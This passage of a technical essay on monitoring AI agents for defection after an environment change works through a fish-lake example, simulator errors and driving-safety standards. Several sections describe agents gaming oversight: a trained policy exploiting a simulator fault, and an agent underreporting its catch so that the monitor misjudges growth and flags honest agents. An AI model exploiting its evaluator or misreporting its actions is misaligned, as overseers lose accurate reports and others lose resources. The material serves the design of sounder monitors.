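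A small error in g can also reverse the standard. At δ = 0.9, conserving the lake is worthwhile only if g is above 1.11. If the simulator uses g = 1.12, the standard is about 2.1 fish each, but if it uses g = 1.1, the standard is 20 each, which empties the lake. The monitor therefore has to check δ and g together.

### Wrong dynamics

The monitor has to estimate g from counts of fish, and small counting errors can change the reference catch a lot. In the earlier case where one agent took 10 fish and the others took 4 each, 74 fish remained and 92.5 were there next period. If each count could be off by 5%, g could be anywhere from 1.13 to 1.38, and the reference catch from 2.3 to 5.5. If the reference is 2.3, a monitor with a tolerance of 1 fish flags an agent that takes 4.

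These figures assume that the simulator has the right form and only a parameter's value is uncertain, as in the favourable econirl tests. The fish population in a real lake might grow more slowly when it is crowded, or lose its young in a warm year, and no single value of g would describe its growth.

Errors also compound over a rollout. If the simulator uses g = 1.3, its forecast for the next period is only 4% too high. But 5 fish left alone for ten periods become 46.6 in the real lake and 68.9 in the simulator, which is 48% too high. A monitor who tests only one-period forecasts will overestimate how well the simulator predicts recovery from a collapse.

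### When training exploits a fault

Some simulator errors do no harm until a policy is trained in the simulator. Suppose the lake program fails when the lake is empty, and a programmer fixes this by starting every period with at least 20 fish. While the agents keep the stock between 60 and 100, this minimum never applies, so the simulator works correctly and checking it against ordinary records reveals no error.

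Training will produce a policy that exploits the floor. In the simulator, the group can take all 100 fish in the first period and still take 20 in every later period, as many as it would get by conserving. Taking the extra 80 fish doesn't reduce later simulated catches, so this is the simulator's best joint policy for any δ. In the real lake, it would leave no fish for the second period. A monitor using this policy as its reference would clear an agent that took 20 fish in the first period and record one that took 4 as taking 16 too few.

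Cohen and colleagues list this among the known failures of reinforcement learning, citing earlier work in which a policy could earn high reward in a simulation by exploiting the simulation's errors and then earn little in the real world. They also describe a related experiment by Gao and colleagues (2023), who built a "real" reward function and a simpler proxy that closely agreed with it on the behaviour of an initial policy. As training on the proxy moved the policy further from its starting point, the real reward rose and then fell, roughly along a parabola. The errors in that experiment were in the reward rather than in a simulator's dynamics, but the mechanism is similar because the two functions agreed on the initial policy's behaviour and training moved the new policy away from that behaviour.

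For a monitor, this qualifies the earlier advice to prefer the training run with the highest score. If nine runs earn a discounted total of about 400 fish and a tenth earns 480, the tenth may have found a better way to cooperate, or it may have found a fault in the simulator. In the lake example, a hand calculation shows that it found a fault, because no policy can earn more than 400 in the real lake, the discounted value of 20 fish a period at δ = 0.95. Where no such calculation is possible, the monitor can run the suspicious policy in a simulator that a different team built from different code. The policy should keep its advantage there unless that advantage depends on the first simulator's floor.

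The monitor should also list the states that the reference itself visits and check the simulator in those states. Even if the simulator has matched a thousand records from a nearly full lake, those records don't test its predictions of what happens after the reference empties the lake.

### Simulated people

A monitor can train all the AI agents together but can't retrain the customers, drivers or fishers they deal with, so the simulator has to imitate these people. Developers now widely use language models for this.

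*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 real people on 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent serves a customer through conversation. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote in a uniform style and lacked realistic frustration and ambiguity, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulated users also gave uniformly more positive feedback, while the people made finer distinctions across eight aspects of quality.

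In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested τ-bench's retail tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Testing with simulated users understated agents' performance on difficult tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones. An agent's success rate changed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. The simulations were least representative of people who spoke African American Vernacular English or Indian English.

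Subtracting a fixed amount from the simulated scores would therefore not correct them. It would worsen the underestimate on difficult tasks and hide the differences between groups of speakers. Given the 9-point spread, a 5-point gap between the agent's success rate with real customers and the reference's with simulated ones may reflect only the monitor's choice of language model.

This evidence is recent. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) reports that few studies directly compare simulated and human users in interactive settings. The two 2026 studies measured how well existing agents completed tasks. They did not train a reference policy with the simulated users or judge whether any agent had defected, so applying their results to a monitor is an inference.

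The excess of positive feedback probably matters most, because an action counts as defection only if others lose more than the agent gains. Suppose a sales agent gains 2 points by pushing an upgrade that customers don't need, and the customers lose 3 points on average. If the simulated customers report a loss of only 1 point, the monitor will clear the agent because its gain appears to exceed their loss.

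Simulated partners who are too accommodating cause a similar error in the lake example. Suppose the simulator contains four fishers who always cut their catch to keep the group's total at 20. A fifth agent trained for the group's total can take 12 while the others take 2 each, without reducing the total. Real fishers might keep taking 4 each. The group would then take 28, and the next period would start with 90 fish, but the monitor would clear an agent that took 12 because the reference policy also takes 12.

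Simulated people can also make the reference too strict. If simulated customers always give their order number at the first request, the reference learns to ask only once. A careful agent with a confused customer may need to ask three times, and the monitor could wrongly flag this as wasting the customer's time.

### Data that the judged agent helped to produce

The monitor usually fits the simulator to post-change records that the agent under review helped produce. The agent's conduct can therefore influence the reference it is judged against, even if the monitor trains that reference from random policies, as advised in the previous section.

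Suppose the agents respond to the slowdown too cautiously and take 2 fish each. They leave 90, and the lake returns to 100. A monitor who divides the stock after regrowth by the stock left after fishing gets a growth factor of 100/90 = 1.11 and trains a reference that takes 2 each. Whenever the lake refills, this method reproduces the group's own catch, because a group that takes C fish produces an estimate of 100/(100 − C), and the largest sustainable catch at that growth factor is exactly C. The monitor appears to be measuring the lake but is copying the group's habits, so it will flag the first agent that raises its catch to the correct 4.

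The mistake is to ignore the lake's capacity. With enough room, 90 fish would have become 112.5, so the monitor can infer from a full lake only that g is at least 1.11. To estimate g more precisely, it needs data from a period when the stock did not fully recover, or a measurement of growth somewhere the limit doesn't apply.

An agent can also distort the data by underreporting its catch. Suppose one agent takes 10 fish and reports 4, while the other four each take 4 and report 4. The monitor calculates that 80 fish remain, but the true number is 74. When 92.5 appear in the next period, the monitor calculates g = 92.5/80 = 1.16, and the reference catch falls to 2.7 fish per agent. The hidden catch looks like slow growth, so the monitor flags the four honest agents for taking 1.3 fish too many each.

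The best protection is an independent count of the fish. Without one, the monitor can fit the simulator with and without the records that the agent supplied. If the two resulting references differ by more than the tolerance, the verdict depends on the agent's records.

### Testing the simulator on data from after the change

Before using the reference, the monitor should set aside some records from after the change, fit the simulator to the rest and check how well it predicts the ones set aside. Records from before the change wouldn't work for this check, because a simulator that still had g = 2 would predict them perfectly.

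The held-out records must also come from states where the candidate simulators disagree. This table gives the next stock each simulator predicts for the lake.

| Fish left after the catch | g = 1.1 | g = 1.25 (true) | g = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 80 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| 74 | 81.4 | 92.5 | 100 |
| 65 | 71.5 | 81.25 | 97.5 |

If the group leaves 92 fish, all three simulators pass. If it behaves correctly and leaves 80, the test rules out g = 1.1 but not g = 1.5. The dangerous overestimate can therefore go undetected until the agents overfish. To detect it sooner, a monitor could arrange a trial in a small enclosed part of the lake, where temporary overfishing does little harm.

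Simulated people need the same test against real conversations. The monitor can check whether simulated customers complain, give up or leave out information about as often as customers in the held-out records did. Separate results for each group of customers are important because a good average can hide differences like those Seshadri and colleagues found.

### Training references across several simulators

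Testing usually leaves a range of plausible simulators. The monitor can train a separate reference in each and report the share that flag the agent. The next table shows this share for catches from a full lake, again with a tolerance of 1 and δ = 0.95. The wide range has nine simulators, with growth factors from 1.10 to 1.50 in steps of 0.05. The narrow range keeps the five that fit the earlier counts of 74 and 92.5 fish, allowing for an error of up to 5% in each count.

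| Agent's catch | Wide range: references that flag it | Narrow range: references that flag it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 5 |
| 4 | 2 of 9 | 1 of 5 |
| 6 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| 7 | 7 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| 10 | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |

If the monitor requires all the references to agree, it can judge only the catches of 2 and 10 under the wide range. Under the narrow range, it can also judge the catch of 7. For 4 and 6, it should withhold the verdict and report what measurement would resolve it. Counts accurate to 2% would put g between about 1.20 and 1.30. In that range, the monitor would clear the agent that takes 4 and flag the one that takes 6, whichever reference it used.

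Requiring full agreement protects compliant agents, but it also lets an agent that takes 6 continue while the monitor improves its counts. If a delay could destroy the lake, the monitor can temporarily limit every agent without accusing any of them.

The share depends on which simulators the monitor included, so it is not the probability that the agent defected. Adding ten more simulators with low growth would raise it without any new evidence. The references can also all agree and be wrong. If all nine lake programs contained the same floor of 20 fish, the five with growth factors up to 1.3 would produce references that empty the lake. Those five are the ones that flag a catch of 6 in the table, so with the floor all nine would clear that catch. For simulated people, a useful range should include language models from different developers, and some real participants as a check on all of them.

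Averaging the references is a poor substitute. The mean of 1.82 and 6.67 is 4.24, which is close to the correct catch only because one value happens to be too low and the other too high. Averaging also hides the disagreement that should have made the monitor withhold a verdict.

### Credibility rules for virtual driving tests

Regulators of automated driving face a related problem, because a car can pass a simulated test that has little to do with real roads. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026. The rules use a competent human driver as the benchmark and, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, require virtual testing tools to meet "strict credibility criteria".

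According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry in a database of vehicle regulations, the forum's late changes to the text included a duty to document what each simulation toolchain covers and identify its limitations. Elliot London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* gives more detail about the earlier draft, under which manufacturers would have to state their assumptions and sources of uncertainty, estimate numerical errors, and explain any discrepancy between simulated and real results. London works for rFpro, which sells driving simulators and has a commercial interest in such rules. But Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's summary of the draft, also describes a requirement that simulations be credible and well understood. It adds that authorities could demand demonstrations, audits or further tests, which matters when the manufacturer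 seeking approval also runs the simulator.

The rules do not accept simulation alone as evidence. *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, by Foretellix, another company that sells testing tools, quotes a provision under which assessors check whether virtual, track and real-world tests together cover enough to support the manufacturer's safety claims. A monitor could likewise use simulated results to support a verdict only in conditions where some real observations exist, and explain any gap.

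ISO (2026), the international standards body, has published a scheme for qualifying virtual test environments. It covers open-loop tests, in which the system's output does not affect what happens next, and closed-loop tests, in which it does. For the lake, predicting each recorded fish stock from the previous one would be an open-loop test. Having the reference policy fish for ten periods would be a closed-loop test, in which small errors compound because each catch changes the next stock.

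These requirements are new and unfinished. One of the two legal instruments, UN Regulation No. 185, is not in force as of early October 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that the regulation would count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties objected within six months. A document of 1 October listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) identifies parts of the credibility and testing provisions that need further work.

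London says that the draft sets no fixed accuracy threshold and instead requires simulation quality to be proportionate to the risk. He suggests the reason is that a simulation's accuracy depends heavily on how its users configure it. The accuracy requirement for a monitor can be more specific, because an error is acceptable if it doesn't change the verdict. With a tolerance of 1 fish, the monitor flags a catch of 7 from a full lake if the simulator's g is below about 1.43, and clears a catch of 4 if g is above about 1.18. An estimate of 1.3 therefore gives the right verdict on both catches, even though it is wrong.

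## Using human conduct or written rules as the reference

A monitor can also use a reference from outside the AI system, either human conduct or written rules. Both kinds of reference are most developed in automated driving, because regulators have to decide whether a machine drives acceptably among people.

### Choosing the people and recording their conduct

The procedure for a human reference has four steps:

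1. Choose whose conduct counts: that of the average person, a competent one, or an ideal one who never tires or looks away.
2. Record what those people do in the relevant situation, which means after the change and with about the same information as the agent.
3. Turn the records into a model that outputs an action for each state, or into a test that the agent passes or fails.
4. State where the result does not apply.

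Suppose ten people fish a neighbouring lake where growth has also slowed. Four of them count the stock before fishing and take 6, 7, 7 and 8 fish, an average of 7. The other six don't count and take 9, 10, 10, 10, 12 and 15, an average of 11. The average for all ten is 9.4. An agent that takes 8 fish is 1.4 below the average for all ten and 1 above the average for the careful fishers who counted.

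The monitor should select careful fishers by whether they counted, not by how little they caught. If it selected them by catch size, "careful" would mean "takes few fish" by definition, and the records could never show that careful people sometimes take too many.

Using a separate lake also helps, because people who work beside AI agents may change their own conduct in response, which would change the human reference too. One respondent to a British government consultation on self-driving cars warned that people might drive more aggressively around automated cars that seemed too cautious.

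### The "careful and competent" driver in UN and British rules

The UN rules for driverless vehicles, adopted in June 2026, require an automated driving system to deliver safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". The regulation describes this standard as a general concept. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on Britain's own safety principles, quotes the wording.

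*First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) describes two parallel instruments. UN Regulation No. 185 is legally binding in places where regulators approve vehicles before sale, such as the EU and Japan. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries such as the United States, China and Canada, which decide whether and how to write it into national law. According to the United Nations notice, Regulation No. 185 will take effect on the day it counts as adopted, which will be the end of January 2027 at the earliest because there is a six-month period for objections.

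Neither instrument sets fixed performance figures, and the manufacturer has to argue that its system meets the benchmark. A proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the concept of a competent and careful driver, taking national differences into account. They could compare the system with a reference driver, assess its behaviour, or combine the two, and the guidance would not presume any approach to be better. Two manufacturers could therefore meet the same legal standard with different reference policies. Britain put forward a similar proposal on 31 May 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

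Sandhu and colleagues also note that the framework assumes a vehicle's software will not learn on the road in ways that change its driving. The agent being judged therefore stays fixed between software updates, so when road conditions change, the benchmark tests how well the approved behaviour works in the new conditions, not how well the vehicle adapts.

Britain has to set its standard under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which requires safety principles aimed at two outcomes. Authorised vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads must be safer with them than without them. Before the Act, the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had considered three standards:

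- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault
- safer overall than the average human driver

These standards permit different conduct. The average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a car could beat it and still drive worse than an ordinary attentive person. A driver who never causes an accident may still do little to avoid the ones that others cause. Everyone who answered the consultation by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else. The Commissions' joint report also covers the view that all three standards are too low.

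The government later proposed the competent and careful driver as the standard, which 56% of respondents supported and 39% opposed. The draft principles of 17 June 2026 keep it. The Department for Transport gives three reasons for not setting a higher standard. Nobody had defined one, people associated many of the same behaviours with it as with careful and competent driving, and exceeding the UN benchmark would probably delay vehicles that could prevent injuries. The last reason is the most debatable because it depends on how long the delay would be and how much safer the first vehicles would be. The department expects a delay but does not estimate its length.

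The Department for Transport concedes that its 2025 call for evidence produced "no clear definition" of careful and competent driving. *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026), also from the department, describes the phrase as the legal benchmark for human drivers. But according to the department's summary of responses to the call for evidence, a few respondents objected that case law on dangerous and careless driving contains no absolute standard, so it cannot supply one for careful and competent driving.

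For cars that keep themselves in lane, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a more concrete definition of the careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the national programme that trains driving examiners. A monitor could record the driving of real people who meet that standard.

The British consultation has since closed. techUK, a trade association that supports the draft, reports in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* that the department will now analyse the responses and that Parliament must approve the final statement before it takes effect.

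### Why Britain chose behaviours over statistics

The draft's ten principles describe how vehicles should behave. For example, vehicles should obey traffic law, anticipate hazards, adapt to road and weather conditions, and act predictably. Some people had instead suggested a numerical target, such as having a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers.

The Department for Transport rejected this mainly for lack of data. Suppose careful drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash before we could be 95% confident that its rate was no higher. The largest dataset the department cites, from the American company Waymo, covers 56.7 million miles. That was enough to measure more common harms, and Waymo's researchers found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. But the department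 takes this as evidence only that Waymo's vehicles are safer than the average driver, and notes that it comes from one operator outside the UK.

Collision figures also arrive too late to be used in deciding whether to allow a vehicle on the road. They vary by type of road, and problems with data collection in some police forces have made local comparisons unreliable. A monitor has the same difficulties after any change in the environment because it starts with no record of outcomes under the new conditions, but it can check behaviour from the first day.

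The weakness of a behavioural standard is that it assumes good behaviour produces good outcomes. The department expects that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers. This expectation could be wrong if the listed behaviours leave out something important. The Act therefore requires annual monitoring of the fleet's safety, which can reveal such an omission once there is enough data.

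Ordinary people also think of good driving as behaviour. In six workshops reported in the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), participants talked about anticipating hazards and choosing a suitable speed, and seldom mentioned casualty figures. Rural participants put more weight on speed and poor visibility, while urban participants put more on pedestrians, so the standard a monitor gets can depend on which people it consults.

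Participants who were shown descriptions of road incidents often assumed that a careful and competent driver would have avoided them. Anyone who judges a case after learning that it ended in a collision is likely to set too high a standard. A monitor that uses human judges should show them only what the agent could have known when it acted, and withhold the outcome until they have said what a careful person would do.

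### Building a model driver

To judge thousands of situations, a monitor needs a model that outputs what the chosen people would do in each one. The 2023 survey *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* distinguishes two qualities such a model must have: carefulness, which means noticing risk in time, and competence, which means handling the car well once the situation is critical. A model that is too careful makes a poor reference because it would hold up traffic, and one based on unskilled drivers sets too low a standard for emergencies.

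Human driving data need to be selected, as the ten fishers were. Under Britain's tenth draft principle, the data should come from comparable places and circumstances and sufficiently represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding.

Waymo's model driver is an example of turning such a choice into a test. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, call it NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict", meaning a driver who is sober and already looking at the danger. Kusano and colleagues, who worked for Waymo, say that no human driver sustains this level, because everyone looks away from the road at times.

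The model has to decide when to react and what to do. The response time depends on how quickly the conflict develops, because people react sooner to a car that suddenly swerves towards them than to one that drifts across gradually. A simple version uses a straight line:

response time = intercept + slope × time for the danger to become obvious

The response time and the time the conflict takes to become obvious both start at the first sign of the conflict. For example, if the intercept were 0.4 seconds and the slope were 0.75, a swerve that becomes obvious in 0.4 seconds would give a response time of 0.7 seconds. A drift that takes 2.4 seconds to become obvious would give 2.2 seconds.

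The intercept determines which percentile of drivers the model represents. Suppose half of the recorded attentive drivers respond sooner than this line predicts, and 90% respond sooner than a line with an intercept of 0.8 would predict. With the 0.8 intercept, the reference would react to the swerve after 1.1 seconds instead of 0.7. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the car would travel another 8 metres before it started to brake.

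Some legal practice uses a single response time instead. Respondents to the British call for evidence said that courts consider 1.6 seconds reasonable for human drivers. In the example, that figure is too lenient for the swerve and too strict for the drift. The next table shows how response time affects the outcome when a car travelling at 20 metres per second brakes at 8 metres per second squared for an obstacle 50 metres ahead.

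| Reference driver's response time | Distance needed to stop | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 seconds | 45 m | Stops 5 m short |
| 1.6 seconds | 57 m | Hits the obstacle at 10.6 m/s |
| 2.5 seconds | 75 m | Hits it at 20 m/s |

An automated car that hits the obstacle at 8 metres per second does better than a driver who takes 1.6 seconds to react and worse than one who takes 1 second, so whether it passes depends on which driver is the reference.

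After the response time, Waymo's version of the model tries braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps whichever manoeuvre turns out best. A real driver has to pick one without knowing the result, so this makes the reference stricter. Kusano and colleagues therefore require the automated system to perform comparably or better within groups of scenarios, but do not expect it to beat the reference in every scenario. The groups are defined by the type of conflict and the other road user involved.

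Comparing results separately for each kind of road user prevents success with one from hiding failure with another. Suppose an automated system avoids 81 of 90 collisions with cars, against the reference's 72, but only 4 of 10 with cyclists, against the reference's 8. It avoids more collisions overall, 85 to 80, despite doing worse with cyclists. For the lake, a monitor could likewise compare the agent with the human reference separately for each group that the agent's catch affects.

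The evidence for the model's quality comes from reconstructed fatal crashes. When NIEON replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake, it prevented 84% of the serious injury risk. This suggests that the benchmark is demanding, but it doesn't show that the model behaves as people do. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that the model involves simplifying assumptions and that some applications of it require expert judgement.

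The test also covers only conflicts that another road user started, so it cannot show whether the automated car created the danger by driving too fast or too close. *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (Reddy, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) criticises scenario testing in general for concentrating on collision avoidance. This gap matters more outside driving, because an agent that exploits others usually starts the conflict. A monitor looking for defection therefore needs to know what careful people do when nobody has provoked them.

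### Testing the model against people

A model fitted to records of human behavior can still behave unlike any human. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) tested a published driver model on 3,279 human lane changes in moderately heavy motorway traffic. The researchers trained the model on each lane change and then put it in the same conditions. It crashed or left the road in 41.7% of cases, and in the rest it kept unrealistic safety margins.

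If a monitor used that model as the human reference, an automated car could drive far worse than people do and still match it. The test was also easy, because it used the same situations the model was trained on. After the environment changed, the model would also have to extrapolate, which carries the same risks as using a fitted imitation of an old policy.

The 2021 study recommends checking a model in two stages, and a monitor can do the same. The first check is whether the model chooses the right kind of action, such as changing lanes without a crash. The second is whether its timing and distances fall within what human drivers accept, with separate limits for each kind of action. For the lake, the monitor would first check whether the model cuts its catch at all when growth slows, and then whether the size and timing of the cut are close to those of the careful fishers. A model that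 overfished for months and then stopped entirely could match their average catch over a year but fail both checks.

According to the 2023 survey, a model that moves like a human does not necessarily respond to others. A driver model might follow a realistic path through recorded traffic and keep following it even when the car ahead does something different. To judge cooperation, the monitor should test how the model responds to other agents, including ones that behave badly.

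### Conduct set by a formula

A rule-based reference needs no human records. The distance a car should keep from the car in front is a good example, because it follows from the mechanics of braking. If both cars brake hard, the following car stops in time when the gap is at least

gap = v × r + v² / (2b) − u² / (2c)

Here v, r and b are the following car's speed, response time and braking rate, and u and c are the speed and braking rate of the car in front. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving formulas from the company Mobileye, uses a stricter version that assumes the following car accelerates during its response time.

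Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, the response time is 1 second, the front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared and the following car brakes at 6. The gap must be at least 20 + 33.3 − 25 = 28.3 metres. If rain halves both braking rates, the same formula gives a minimum gap of 20 + 66.7 − 50 = 36.7 metres.

A monitor using the fixed rule "keep 28 metres" would still approve that gap in the rain. The formula can adapt because it includes braking rates, which change on a wet road, but somebody has to measure the new rates. If the monitor keeps using the dry-road values, the formula is no better than the fixed number.

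A formula also covers only the situations its designers thought of. If another driver cuts in and leaves a gap of 10 metres, the automated car is too close through no fault of its own. The rule has to state who must restore the gap and how quickly, or the monitor will attribute the violation to the wrong driver. And if a car always keeps a gap of 37 metres in dense traffic, other drivers may cut in repeatedly.

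### Rules for the lake

The rules "take at most 10 each" and "leave at least 50 fish" allowed the same total catch before the change, but they lead to different catches once growth slows. The next table shows the catch that the group of five can sustain each period if it starts with a full lake and fishes up to each rule's limit. It also includes "leave at least 80", the right limit for g = 1.25, and the more general "leave enough for the lake to refill".

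| Rule | g = 2 | g = 1.25 | g = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take at most 10 each | 50 | None: the stock runs out in the third period | None: the stock runs out in the third period |
| Leave at least 50 | 50 | 12.5 | 5 |
| Leave at least 80 | 20 | 20 | 8 |
| Leave enough to refill | 50 | 20 | 9.1 |

The catch limit fails completely because it fixes the amount to take, and that amount was only safe at the old growth rate. Agents cannot empty the lake while they obey the rules that set a minimum stock. Even the outdated floor of 50 stops the decline, although it leaves each agent with 2.5 fish a period instead of 4.

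"Leave at least 80" works perfectly at g = 1.25, but before the change it would have been too strict and reduced the group's catch by 30 fish a period. It also falls short at g = 1.1, though this is a much smaller failure than an empty lake. The 80 fish grow back to only 88, so the group can take 8 a period instead of the 9.1 it could take by leaving 90.9.

In practice, however, a floor is harder to obey than a catch limit, because an agent has to know the stock and what the others are taking, not only its own catch. If four agents each take 5 fish from the full lake and a fifth then takes 4, only the fifth brings the stock below 80, even though it took its fair share and the others took more than theirs.

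The monitor can fix this by dividing the fish above the floor equally, so each agent may take (stock − 80) / 5. That gives a catch of 4 from a full lake and 2.5 when the stock is 92.5, which matches the retrained reference in both states. If the stock falls below 80, nobody may fish.

### People also misjudge new conditions

Careful people can misjudge a changed environment, and an evaluator who uses their conduct as the reference will then approve the wrong conduct. The four fishers who counted the stock took 7 each on average, which is more than the slowed lake can support.

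People may notice the problem and still choose a poor solution. In the earlier case, all five agents overfished once and left 62.5 fish for the second period. Suppose the human reference comes from fishers who take only what grew back since last time, a habit that sounds sensible. The table compares that habit with the two-period closure under the retrained reference.

| Period | Stock under the habit | Group catch | Stock when rested | Group catch |
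|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.5 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 62.5 | 12.5 | 78.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 62.5 | 12.5 | 97.7 | 17.7 |
| 5 | 62.5 | 12.5 | 100 | 20 |

The lake never recovers under this habit, although the steady stock and catches make it look like successful adaptation. By the end of the seventh period, the group that rested the lake has caught 77.7 fish since the second period, against 75 for the group that kept the habit, and the lead grows by 7.5 fish in every later period. As with the retrained reference, the monitor also has to consider whether the fishers can survive a closure.

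Some respondents to the British call for evidence argued that people handle new situations better than machines do. This may be true, but the summary reports it as an opinion. The summary also mentions a government study that found new drivers became significantly safer in the months after passing their test, which suggests that even qualified people perform worse in unfamiliar circumstances.

A monitor can reduce the problem by recording people after they have had time to learn about the new conditions, and by comparing the agent with people who have had equal time. The early records can still help the monitor check how much time it allows the agent for learning. If careful fishers typically need three periods to notice that growth has slowed, the monitor can compare that with the time it allows an agent with the same information.

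### Human limits and machine abilities

A human reference can excuse an agent that could easily have done better. In the obstacle example, an automated car able to react in 0.3 seconds would need only 31 metres to stop. If it waited 1.6 seconds and crashed, it would match the response time that courts accept, even though it could have stopped 19 metres short of the obstacle. Several respondents objected to the British standard for this reason, arguing that it was unambitious for machines that have better sensors and never get distracted.

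Human conduct can serve as a minimum. Britain's draft describes its standard as a minimum, and a monitor can add a requirement that the agent use abilities it already has when doing so has little downside. But that requirement also needs a definition. A rule such as "React as fast as your sensors allow" could make a car brake sharply for every plastic bag, which would endanger the driver behind.

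The comparison can also be too harsh. Respondents noted that some camera-based systems work poorly in bad weather, so an automated car may be unable to drive as a person would in the same rain. It is then fairer to judge whether the car should have been on the road at all. Britain's ninth draft principle takes this approach by requiring vehicles to operate only within the limits of their design.

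Unlike people, copies of one system also share the same errors. If one fisher in a hundred misreads the stock, the other 99 still protect the lake, but if all five agents run the same faulty policy, they all overfish in the same period. Respondents raised the same concern about automated vehicles, which vary less than human drivers and might be consistently wrong in certain scenarios. A monitor should therefore consider what would happen if every copy did what this agent did, even where an occasional person does the same without harm.

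### Situations without a human counterpart

Human records don't cover some of the situations an agent faces. Human drivers don't have to detect software faults in their own perception, or decide whether a lesson from one car should change how a whole fleet behaves. In the lake example, an AI agent might read all five catch reports within a second and revise its own catch before anyone else has landed a fish. No human catch is comparable, because people don't fish under those conditions.

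The monitor could ask people what a careful agent ought to do in such a case. It should label their answers as judgements about a hypothetical, not as recorded conduct. Workshop participants described good driving partly as "common sense" and "intuition", which aren't much help where people have no relevant experience.

Written rules are usually the better reference for abilities that people lack. The British draft includes principles for two matters specific to automated vehicles: staying within the limits of the authorisation and designing for the territory where the vehicle will operate. It leaves others, such as software updates and cybersecurity, to different parts of the law. A monitor can divide its work the same way, using human conduct as the reference for ordinary interactions and written rules for abilities that people lack, as long as it states which reference covers which situations.

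### Gaps in written rules

Rules are incomplete, so an agent can follow them and still do harm. For example, a rule that agents must leave at least 80 fish in a lake does not restrict which fish they take. They could obey it by leaving 80 young fish and taking every breeding adult, but the lake would then produce no new fish in the next period.

Broad wording closes such gaps but makes the verdict less certain. The seventh British draft principle includes being "considerate around" vulnerable road users. Clinch and Chamberlayne report in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport* that their law firm found this weaker than the careful and competent standard and asked for stronger wording. techUK wants further guidance and flexible application that takes context into account. Both concerns arise because two assessors could disagree about whether the same manoeuvre was considerate. They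 would always agree under "take at most 10", but their answer would be wrong after growth slowed.

A monitor can get some of the benefit of each by writing a rule that includes the purpose, a number, and a test for when the number no longer works. For the lake, the rule could be "leave at least 80 fish, and raise the floor if 80 fish fail to grow back to 100". At g = 1.1, the group leaves 80 and finds 88, so the monitor calculates g = 88/80 and raises the floor to 90.9. The test can't detect faster growth, because the lake fills up either way. If growth recovers to 2, the monitor needs a separate trial, like the enclosed one suggested earlier, to learn that a floor of 50 would now be enough.

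## Applying several references to one record and reading their disagreements

A monitor with several references can apply all of them to the same record. When they disagree, the pattern of disagreement can help show whether to check the agent, the simulator or the reference next.

### One period, five references

Suppose growth in the five-agent lake has just slowed from 2 to 1.25. In the first period after the change, with 100 fish in the lake, four of the agents take 10, 7, 4 and 0. The fifth also takes 4, so the tables leave it out.

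The frozen policy takes 10 fish from a full lake, and a policy retrained with the correct growth factor takes 4. A policy retrained in an optimistic simulator, with a growth factor of 1.5, takes 6.67. A written rule requires the group to leave 80 fish, which allows each agent up to 4. The human figure of 6 is invented and represents careful fishers on a similar lake. The table shows how far each catch is above or below each reference.

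| Agent's catch | Frozen (10) | Retrained (4) | Optimistic simulator (6.67) | Rule (up to 4) | Human, invented (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | +6 | +3.33 | +6 | +4 |
| 7 | −3 | +3 | +0.33 | +3 | +1 |
| 4 | −6 | 0 | −2.67 | 0 | −2 |
| 0 | −10 | −4 | −6.67 | −4 | −6 |

The monitor allows a difference of up to 1 fish. A one-sided test flags only catches that are too high, while a two-sided test also flags catches that are too low. The rule sets a maximum catch, so a low catch cannot break it in either test.

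| Agent's catch | References that flag it, one-sided | References that flag it, two-sided |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Retrained, optimistic, rule, human | Retrained, optimistic, rule, human |
| 7 | Retrained, rule | Frozen, retrained, rule |
| 4 | None | Frozen, optimistic, human |
| 0 | None | Frozen, retrained, optimistic, human |

The two-sided frozen test flags the agent that adapted correctly and clears the one that took 10 fish. Counting two-sided flags doesn't help, because the agent that took no fish gets four flags, as many as the agent that took 10. The one-sided tests do better because taking too few fish harms nobody in this lake.

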